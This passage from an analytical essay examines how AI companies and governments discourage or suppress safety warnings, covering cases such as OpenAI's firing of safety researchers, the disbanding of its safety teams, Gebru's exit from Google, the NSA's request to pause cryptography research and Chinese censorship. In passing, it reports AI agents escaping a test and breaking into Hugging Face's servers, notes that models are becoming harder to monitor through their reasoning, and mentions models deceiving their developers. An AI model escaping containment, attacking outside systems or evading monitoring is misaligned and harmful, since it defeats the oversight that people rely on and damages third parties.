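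In July 2024 a co-founder of Anthropic acknowledged that some of its past severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses, and said the company would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. Both companies kept their confidentiality agreements, which the open letter on the right to warn had criticised a few weeks after OpenAI backed down on its non-disparagement terms.

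### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner had worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people.

He gave his own account two months later on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He had written a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's defences against foreign spies were "egregiously insufficient", and after a serious security incident he sent it to some members of the board. HR gave him a formal warning for sending it.

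The alleged leak involved a separate document, a paper about safety preparations. Aschenbrenner had removed what he thought was sensitive and asked three outside researchers to comment on it. OpenAI objected to a passage about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He said that sharing drafts this way was normal at the time, and that the company told him he was being fired, rather than just warned again, because of the memo.

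OpenAI said that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised "did not lead to his separation" and disputed his description of its security. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had gained access to the company's internal messages in early 2023. OpenAI said it had dealt with the break-in and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined.

Aschenbrenner admits sharing the paper, so the disagreement is about whether OpenAI would have fired him for that alone. If someone at the company did say that the memo made the difference, the remark was close to an admission of retaliation. But the only public evidence that anyone said it is Aschenbrenner's own account.

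OpenAI may also have wanted to be rid of Aschenbrenner because he was on the losing side of a leadership dispute, regardless of what he had written about spies. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff signed a letter demanding Altman's return, but Aschenbrenner did not. He recalled that a company lawyer later asked him what he had done during those days and whether his team was loyal.

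### The executive who opposed adult mode

In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had objected to a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. The Wall Street Journal reported that she doubted the company could keep such material away from teenagers and thought its safeguards against child exploitation were too weak. OpenAI said that it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's summary of the Journal's story.

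Either account could be true, since a critic of a product can also mistreat a colleague. The evidence that would settle the question is in a personnel file that OpenAI has good reason to keep private. The dismissal came before the planned release, which is only mildly suspicious under Brian Martin's test of timing. OpenAI releases something every few weeks, so almost any dismissal of senior staff would come shortly before a launch.

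### Three researchers fired in October 2026

The best-documented dispute began after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation.

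Both researchers were trying to keep AI models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning in words before they act, and a person or another model can read that text to catch a harmful plan. Some newer designs may do more of their reasoning in a form that nobody can read. Korbak had been trying to find out why OpenAI's latest models, the Astra class, had become harder to monitor.

Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, coined the term "pacing" for slowing down the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for pacing.

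News that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, came out on 1 October. OpenAI first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. OpenAI responded the next day that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, quoting CNBC). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

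The letter and the researchers' own posts on X answer several accusations, some of which they knew only as office rumours.

Korbak wrote that the head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. He was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but no one specified what he had said or when, or put the reason in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was still working out its rules while he was doing it.

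OpenAI did not connect the firings with METR when it spoke to Forlini. But it told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the three employees' work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). That seems to imply that some of the mishandling involved this work, which would partly confirm what Korbak says he heard.

Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. He had been trying to get AI companies to agree jointly to keep their models monitorable, which required talking to other companies. According to the letter, board members and top executives knew about the effort, and he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. OpenAI has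 not said publicly which of these claims it disputes.

Wang's case was about her access to an executive's email account, which she had been given for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so, and the executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes. If her account is accurate, this is a strange reason to dismiss anyone. OpenAI replied that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, so it may have been referring to something else.

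All three denied giving The Information the material for its September article about Astra's design and the security concerns it raised. They said the article had harmed their efforts to get companies to limit unmonitorable designs. They had also heard a rumour about a memo shared at board level, but nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

More details emerged later in October. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs, and that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging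 an executive meeting room. A company in that position would worry about leaks even if it had no quarrel with its safety staff.

Using disappearing messages is poor evidence for or against a leak, because many people use them for ordinary privacy and people who leak secrets use them too. They also destroy the record that could have cleared the three researchers. OpenAI had itself let people from Redwood examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack, so talking to someone at Redwood was not obviously improper in itself.

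The letter's wording allows both sides to be partly right. The three write that they do not "believe" they exceeded the mandates of their jobs, and that they kept to the company's norms "as they stood at the time". Both statements could be true even if they broke a written policy that their colleagues also ignored. OpenAI says they violated "clear policies" but has not said which ones.

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman for those details in a letter of 29 October. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with a deadline of 13 November. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They also pointed out that OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August without mentioning the two employees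 who had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack.

The researchers' most concrete fear was that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR. Instead, the company announced in mid-November that METR would be one of four embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work within the company. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted to end outside scrutiny. It is weaker evidence about whether the company wanted its own employees to talk freely to outsiders, because OpenAI can decide what an evaluator sees under a formal agreement but not in a private chat.

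### Why a pretext is hard to prove

A pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one, and it works best when the stated reason is true. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 50 of whom are outspoken about safety, and that 30% of the outspoken employees and 30% of the rest have broken a rule about handling information. The company has time to investigate 100 people.

| Who the company investigates | Rule-breakers it finds | Outspoken employees among them |
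|---|---|---|
| 100 people chosen at random | 30 | 1 or 2 |
| All 50 outspoken employees and 50 others | 30 | 15 |

In both cases, the company can truthfully say that everyone it fired had broken the rules. In the second case, half of those fired are critics, although critics make up only 5% of the staff and are no more likely than other employees to break a rule. To prove unfair treatment, an employee would need the company's records of whom it investigated and how it handled the violations it found among other staff.

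Even the records might not settle it, because safety researchers deal with outsiders more than most staff do, so a company looking for leaks could have an innocent reason to start with them. Applying Martin's double standard test properly would mean comparing safety researchers with recruiters, staff who negotiate with business partners, or others who had similar access and outside contacts but had never criticised anything.

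Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the petition for pacing, and there is no public sign that the company dismissed people for signing. Its chief scientist had also said publicly that monitorability was fragile and getting worse, which was the main technical point in the researchers' letter. So OpenAI probably did not fire anyone for these opinions alone.

Korbak, Balesni and Aschenbrenner had all discussed their work with people outside the company. The two employees who emailed executives about monitoring kept their warning inside and, as far as anyone has reported, were not punished. Thiokol's engineers also went unpunished until they spoke to investigators. Punishment may tend to start when a warning leaves the company, because only then can it embarrass anyone. But that is also when a company has a genuine interest in confidentiality, so the pattern fits an honest employer as well as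 a vindictive one.

OpenAI's refusal to explain itself is also ambiguous. A company with good grounds could still keep quiet to protect employees' privacy, avoid a defamation suit or keep model designs secret. But these motives don't explain why it would not give the three researchers its reasons in writing, as Balesni invited it to do. The most likely explanation is that lawyers dislike creating documents that an opponent could use in court, whether or not the company's grounds are good.

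In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), Nolan concludes that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. The dispute supports this, because OpenAI controlled the evidence about both the Hugging Face attack and its dismissal of Korbak and Balesni, who had worked on the inquiry into the attack.

### Dissolving the safety teams

A company can weaken its critics by breaking up the group they work in, without dismissing anyone. OpenAI has dissolved a safety team four times in a little over two years.

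OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024. It had announced the team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about priorities for some time, until they reached "a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). He also said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply across its research.

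In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for human-level AI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, had just resigned. Fortune's *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024) described his resignation as the latest in a series. Brundage wrote on leaving that OpenAI, the other leading companies and the world were not ready, but added that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial.

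OpenAI also dissolved its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The team's six or seven members had worked to explain the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI moved them to similar work elsewhere and gave their leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. A spokesperson called the change a routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company. OpenAI dissolved another safety team in August 2026, the month after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

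The case for integrating safety researchers into the teams that train models is serious. A separate safety team may see a model only near the end of development, when changing the design is expensive and everyone else wants to launch. Researchers who work alongside the people training the model can catch a problem in the first week. Integration may also lead other engineers to treat safety as part of their own job.

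When a company disbands its safety team, it loses a group with its own leader and budget. Jan Leike could say that his team at OpenAI was short of computing power because the company had made the team a public promise, which he could compare with what it received. Once a team's members are spread across other projects, each reports to a manager with a launch date, and nobody outside can tell whether the total safety effort has grown or shrunk. A safety researcher who objects to a launch is then one member of a product team, with no senior colleague whose job is to take the objection higher.

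Judging each change fairly would require knowing whether the staff and computing power devoted to the work rose or fell afterwards. There is a little evidence about the May 2024 change. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to providing the promised 20%. Those refusals came before the reorganisation, so they show that a separate team can be left short of resources just as an integrated one can.

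A company may also dissolve a team for reasons other than retaliation. The first two teams broke up after their leaders had resigned, and it can be reasonable to reorganise a team that has lost its leader. Retaliation and the loss of its leaders could both explain the end of Superalignment, because the leaders may have left over the same neglect that later ended the team.

The Decoder, citing Vox, counted at least seven people who had worked on the safety of human-level AI and left OpenAI between November 2023 and May 2024. Five had resigned and OpenAI had dismissed two. In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the number of such staff had fallen, by his estimate, from about 30 to about 16. He thought that people were giving up individually rather than as part of a plan. Hirschman would have predicted this of an organisation whose most worried members can easily leave, although the estimate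 comes from one former employee with a grievance. The 394 signatures two years later show that OpenAI still had critics.

### Deciding what researchers may publish

Employees can warn outsiders through research papers without leaking anything, but only if their employer approves the paper. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over approval of one such paper.

Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team and had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the dangers of large language models, the kind of system that later powered ChatGPT. They argued that the models used a great deal of energy, absorbed prejudice from their training text and could mislead people by producing fluent language without understanding it. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied that she would do so if managers told her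 who had reviewed the paper and what they had said; otherwise she would agree a date to leave. She also complained on an internal mailing list about how the company treated women and minorities.

Google then announced that it had accepted her resignation, effective immediately. She said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, said the paper had arrived for review a day before the deadline, although the rules required two weeks' notice, and that it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. The company also objected to her email to the mailing list.

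Outsiders can apply a version of the double standard test here because Gebru's colleagues described how Google treated other papers. They said that reviewers often approved work at short notice and that managers didn't normally enforce the two-week rule. If so, Dean's first reason doesn't explain why Google stopped this paper. His second reason, that the paper omitted recent work, might explain it, but academic reviewers usually deal with omissions by asking for revisions, and the conference accepted the paper. The dismissal is harder to judge because Gebru had given an ultimatum, which a manager is entitled to refuse.

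Google's chief executive apologised for how Gebru's departure had made some employees doubt their place at the company, but did not say that the decision had been wrong. Two months later Google dismissed her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching her own work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google accused Mitchell of moving confidential files out of the company, and the stated offence at OpenAI six years later was also about handling information.

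Reuters found that Google had added an extra review for papers on sensitive topics. In at least one case, a manager told the authors to "strike a positive tone". After such a review, a paper can be accurate in every sentence and still leave readers less worried than its authors are. Reports softened on their way up through management can have the same effect.

Former OpenAI staff have made similar complaints. Kokotajlo described a chilling effect on people who tried to publish research about the risks of human-level AI, and said the communications and lobbying departments were gaining influence. Brundage, who had helped write OpenAI's publication rules, thought it reasonable for a company to have some, but found that OpenAI's had become too restrictive for him. His complaint is more persuasive than a blanket one because he conceded the company's main point.

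WIRED reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that their team was torn between doing rigorous research and acting as the company's advocate. Other sources told the magazine that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about harm to jobs. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a memo to staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects but, as the leading company in the field, should build solutions as well as publish research about problems. An OpenAI spokesman said the company had broadened its economic research.

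Nobody outside these companies knows how many papers they have held back, or why. Outsiders can't tell whether a review stopped a paper because it would help someone build a weapon or because the press office disliked it. Companies could publish a yearly count of papers submitted, changed and refused, with the broad reason for each, without risking their secrets.

### How far the comparison with Lushan holds

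AI companies have less power over employees who dissent than the Chinese Communist Party had over Peng Dehuai. An AI company can take away a job and perhaps some shares. The party that condemned Peng at Lushan also ran the army, the courts and the newspapers, and it could decide where he lived and whether he went to prison, so he had nowhere to go. Leike joined Anthropic within a month of leaving OpenAI, and Kokotajlo ended up with his equity and his freedom to speak. Another researcher, who quit OpenAI over its advertising plans, explained why in The New York Times. Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind in June 2026 and published an account of it in Transformer, an AI newsletter.

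The critics also get to make their case in public. Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their side a week after their dismissal became known. The national press reported it alongside OpenAI's, and members of Congress took up their case within the month. Politicians also listened to Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic and OpenAI employee. In China, two months after the meeting at Lushan, officials all over the country were reading Peng's surrender, and no newspaper there would print a defence of him. So the famine, in which officials suppressed the news itself, is a bad guide to what would happen to a warning that has already reached the public.

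The comparison fits better inside the company. Much of an employee's wealth may be in shares that are hard to sell, and confidentiality agreements limit what anyone can say in public. The field is also small, so someone who leaves one frontier AI company on bad terms will probably apply to another where former colleagues now work. A foreign employee may need the job to keep a visa. These pressures are nothing like a labour camp, but the interviews by Milliken and colleagues suggest that much smaller risks are enough to keep people quiet.

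OpenAI's response also uncomfortably resembles that of Liu Shaoqi, who conceded that much of Peng's letter was correct but still defended the purge. The day before the three researchers published their letter, an unnamed research leader told OpenAI's staff that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. In the same memo, which OpenAI shared with NPR, the leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI's distinction between the opinion and the offence holds if the charges of mishandling information are true and it would have fired anyone else for the same thing. An innocent company would make the same statements, so the resemblance is only a reason to ask for the evidence.

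The most important part of the comparison for safety is that Peng's fate frightened officials who had never met him. Wang thought everyone still at OpenAI would learn from the firings that they "could be next, without being told why". Vague rules make this fear worse. Employees who know that sharing a certain type of document will get them fired can avoid doing that and still say what they think, but if they don't know what their colleagues did wrong, the safe course is to stop talking to outside researchers altogether, and perhaps to stop putting doubts in writing.

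The three researchers say that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They are in a position to hear this, but they also have an interest in believing it, and no one has published a survey or a count of internal safety reports from before and after 1 October. The public resignations and petitions of 2026 suggest that AI employees in general are far from silenced, but they are weaker evidence about whether an engineer who has just seen one bad test result would tell METR.

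## How governments could suppress warnings about AI

Governments have stronger means of silencing critics than AI companies do. They can classify the evidence, prosecute anyone who reveals it and, in some countries, delete what critics write. In the clearest recent American cases, officials lost their posts after unwelcome findings about employment and bomb damage, so applying these cases to AI takes some inference.

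### Two dismissals in August 2025

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier figures for May and June by a total of 258,000. Hours later President Trump ordered the dismissal of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and wrote that the numbers were "rigged" to make him and the Republicans look bad.

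The administration's better argument was that the figures were unreliable. The revision was unusually large, and fewer employers were answering the bureau's surveys than in the past. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said the president wanted his own people in charge so that the figures would be more trustworthy. But the bureau always revises its first estimates, because many employers reply late, and the commissioner sees the figures only after the staff have compiled them. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. The charge of bias also fits badly with the bureau's announcement in August 2024, less than three months before the presidential election, that it had probably overstated a year's job growth under President Biden by 818,000.

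Three weeks after McEntarfer's dismissal, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. In June the agency had judged that American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had set the country's nuclear programme back by only a few months. Trump had already said that the strikes "obliterated" the sites. The assessment was preliminary and made with low confidence, but someone leaked it to the press. The White House called it wrong, and the head of the CIA announced new intelligence that Iran would need years to rebuild. Officials said only that Hegseth had lost confidence in Kruse.

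The evidence of punishment is much stronger for McEntarfer than for Kruse, because the president gave her figures as his reason for firing her. Hegseth removed Kruse two months after the assessment, and may have objected more to the leak than to the conclusion. He also removed two other senior officers that day, neither of whom ran an intelligence agency, and had dismissed many more earlier in the year.

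Dismissing McEntarfer did not stop the bureau from reporting bad news. On 5 September it reported just 22,000 new jobs for August and changed its June figure from a small gain to a loss. Its staff follow published methods and a fixed calendar, and outside economists would notice if a number looked wrong. A government test of an AI model usually has none of these protections.

### What an official testing AI could learn from this

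The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models for the government. Suppose an official there finds that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, a week before a launch that the president has praised.

Officials could learn from August 2025 to keep quiet, but also to delay their findings or make them less precise. McEntarfer's bureau corrected an early estimate, and the president treated the correction as proof of cheating. Kruse's agency labelled an early judgement uncertain, which made it easy to dismiss. Early results from AI tests are nearly always uncertain and often need correcting. An official who wants to avoid both problems will wait for a result that is unlikely to change, and by then the model may have been on sale for months. Officials can also protect themselves by leaving out numbers that others could later call wrong.

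This is an inference, since nobody has shown that an official at the centre delayed or softened a finding because of what happened to McEntarfer or Kruse.

### Calling the danger a hoax

Politicians can discourage warnings without dismissing anyone. On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. That remark made his view clear to the officials who work for him. In Prendergast's model of yes-men, an employee who knows the boss's view does best by shifting what they report towards it.

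Trump's tone then changed. In early October he announced an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A month later he told reporters that he did not "mind guardrails" if they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". An official would probably conclude that reporting a danger was safer than it had been in September, but that recommending a strict rule was still unwise. The original remark was also narrower than it sounds, because an official who finds that a model is good at hacking is not contradicting a president who doubts that AI will kill everyone.

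On 5 October Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, put pressure on Anthropic over its warnings about AI. He wrote to Dario Amodei, its chief executive, to complain of an "alarmist approach" (Stan, 2026, *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei*). Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Moreno asked how it could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning them that its product could lead to their extinction. He objected to Amodei putting the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25% and agreeing with much of what Jacob Coxon said after quitting the company. He also quoted Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, who thought there was more than a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade.

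If Amodei believes the 25% figure, investors are better protected by hearing it, though it's fair to ask how a company squares such beliefs with a share sale. Moreno wanted less talk of this kind and more about how AI could defend the country. One senator's letter has no legal force, and there is no public sign that Anthropic told its staff to say less because of it. The letter could still affect them, because colleagues who shared Hubinger's estimates could see that his candour became a problem for his employer just before an enormous share sale. Stan notes that Anthropic had already told investors that action by the US government was a risk to its business.

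### The pause in cryptography research

While Trump was publicly calling fears of AI a hoax, his administration was privately talking with AI companies about a different danger, that AI might break encryption. Encryption protects payments and messages with mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly without the key. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making much faster progress on such problems than expected. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

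The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked the companies to pause this cryptography research. It also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied. Anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had, and that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November (reprinted in Geo News, 2026, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*). The public learned of the request only in December.

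On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they did not mention a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

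This warning has worked so far. People inside the companies noticed a danger and told an agency that could act, and on 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to the new standards, sooner than the companies had expected. The warning worked partly because the agency already cared about codes and had something definite to do in response. A warning that a president's favourite project is unsafe would have neither advantage.

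Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, supports part of this secrecy. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that people who find a weakness should be careful about disclosing it, particularly while others need time to fix it. She objects to slowing the research itself. A code earns trust by surviving attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of companies. (Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though it is not obvious which side of this argument that favours.)

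The case for a pause depends on the risk of theft. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work, and it cannot steal a discovery that nobody has made. Goldwasser would reply that China may make the discovery anyway, so it matters how soon. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese AI was only 90 days behind. If the gap is the same in cryptography, and Chinese researchers did not pause too, the US has lost most of its lead.

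The NSA was also considering permanent rules that might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and give the agency a first look at any significant findings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees what and when. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead, since nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math".

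The clearance rule may matter most for warnings. One source said that some foreign cryptographers could find their own work classified and no longer be allowed to see it. A researcher in that position who thought the government was handling a weakness badly would have lost the evidence. A colleague with a clearance would still have it, but could go to prison for showing it to a journalist, whereas people who reveal a company's secrets usually get sued or lose their jobs.

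### When secrecy protects the public

By long-standing custom, security researchers who find a flaw tell the people who can fix it, give them a deadline, often 90 days, and then publish. Keeping the flaw secret at first protects the public while it is being fixed, and the deadline stops the people responsible from keeping it secret instead of fixing it.

The deadline matters because the longer defenders take to replace a vulnerable system, the more likely a hostile government is to find the weakness for itself. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of this is 5% each month. The chance that the secret lasts until the system is replaced is then about 74% (0.95⁶) if the work takes six months, but only 29% if it takes two years. Secrecy is therefore most useful when it is short and people use the time. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are replacing the vulnerable cryptography in their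 own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned, which is the right use of that time. They have given no date for publishing the details.

The NSA has mishandled a software flaw before. It spied for years through a flaw in Microsoft Windows and told Microsoft only in 2017, after it had lost control of the code for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft issued a fix, but two months later the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to cripple computers that had not installed the fix, including many in British hospitals. A codebreaking agency has a reason to leave weaknesses open, so if a rule gives it the first look at new ones, someone else needs to check what it does with them.

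The companies are withholding mathematical methods that would help an attacker. They are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, which would help an attacker much less but would let outsiders check whether the companies told the government "promptly". A rival might also learn from the dates how fast the models are improving, so withholding them isn't necessarily sinister. VandeHei reports, with general approval, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and finds it unclear why the administration keeps this quiet. If those models were dangerous, the secrecy prevents other developers from learning why. It also prevents outsiders from objecting if the officials' reasons were bad.

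### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Iranian officials say more than 175 children and teachers died. In the first 24 hours, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders choose what to hit.

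Within a week Reuters reported that an initial military investigation had found American forces likely responsible. The Pentagon then opened a fuller inquiry, and investigators interviewed service members who had taken part, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In June Trump said, "I don't think it was us." In July more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week. They wrote that there was "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A Pentagon official answered that the investigation was continuing. As of 26 November the Pentagon had not published the findings.

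The public therefore knows about the cause only from leaks. O'Connor summarises press reports, based on US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The IBTimes UK headline *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstates AI's role, since the unreleased review reportedly also blamed old intelligence and cuts to the staff working to prevent civilian deaths. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India.

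"Ignored warnings" could mean very different failures. An analyst may have said that this building was a school, and someone who could have stopped the strike may have overruled the objection or never read it. Or staff may have complained months earlier that the target lists were out of date, or that officers trusted the software too much. Until the Pentagon publishes something, outsiders cannot tell which happened, or whether the person who gave the warning suffered for it.

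The pace would have made any warning hard to act on. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared many beforehand and could check several at once, but Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each one. Larry Lewis, who advised the government on reducing civilian harm, thought the biggest risk was nobody checking afterwards. Without that check, the same error can enter the next list of targets.

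The government had also removed some of the people most likely to object, which can prevent warnings without anyone having to suppress them. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian deaths, partly by keeping up-to-date maps of where civilians were. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the administration ended it in 2025 as Hegseth made "lethality" a priority. Current and former officials told Allam that the policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm, though some of these officials may have been defending their own work.

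There are legitimate reasons for delay. The war is still going on, the school stood next to or inside a military site, and a full report could reveal how the United States gathers intelligence, though the senators asked only for an unclassified version. After an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, the military published a redacted report within seven months. By late November, the Minab report had taken nearly nine months, which is slow but not unheard of. The stronger reason for suspicion is that the president publicly denied that the United States was responsible while his own military's early findings suggested it was.

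### Which warnings China permits

China's government controls public debate. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019, and later warned that a proposed national internet ID would greatly extend the state's control over people's lives. According to Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, the authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended Lao's account, and state media attacked Lao. Wang thinks reprisals like these have made such criticism rare.

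Yet the Chinese government also pays for research into how AI could go badly wrong. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, including AI helping people make biological weapons and humans losing control of AI. A national AI safety framework issued that September also lists loss of control as a risk. Chinese scientists can therefore publish warnings that advanced AI might escape its makers' control, similar to those the American president called a hoax.

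| Warning or complaint | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| AI could escape human control or help make weapons | State-backed bodies publish it |
| AI takes jobs or helps fraudsters | Appears in public discussion, especially when framed as responsible governance |
| China is becoming an "AI island" and should allow foreign tools | Censors removed articles |
| AI will lower the quality of creative work | Censors removed articles |
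| The state is using technology to watch its citizens | Officials deleted Lao's posts and suspended the account |

The fourth row doesn't quite fit the idea that China allows warnings about machines and bans warnings about the state. An article about bad illustrations poses little threat to the party, but it questions whether AI should be spread through the whole economy, as Xi Jinping had told the government to do in 2025. Complaints about fraud or lost jobs ask officials to manage that policy better. Censors may allow criticism of how the policy is managed but not of the policy itself, though they don't publish their reasons and may simply be inconsistent.

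General dangers are much easier to mention than particular ones, and this matters for safety. An engineer can say that advanced models may deceive their developers without embarrassing anyone, but reporting that a particular model did so last week would embarrass a ministry that wants it released on Friday. China had an advanced system for reporting outbreaks, yet the police still reprimanded a doctor in Wuhan for mentioning one. An engineer in China with bad news about a state-favoured model would also have few places to take it. Wang describes how the government has crushed independent campaign groups and imprisoned human rights lawyers. In the United States, such groups and lawyers often help critics to be heard.

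Company leaders have their own reasons for caution, because they have seen that displeasing the government can have personal consequences. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, largely vanished from public view for years after criticising financial regulators. The authorities also barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while they investigated its sale to Meta. Neither case involved a safety warning.

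All this makes China's apparent calm about AI hard to interpret. In a KPMG survey that Wang cites, 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Many of the 69% probably meant it, since people in China readily use AI tools and find them useful. But they formed their opinions after censors had removed some of the opposing arguments, so the government cannot conclude from the survey that its engineers have no concerns to report.

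## Internal dissent channels and whether they change decisions

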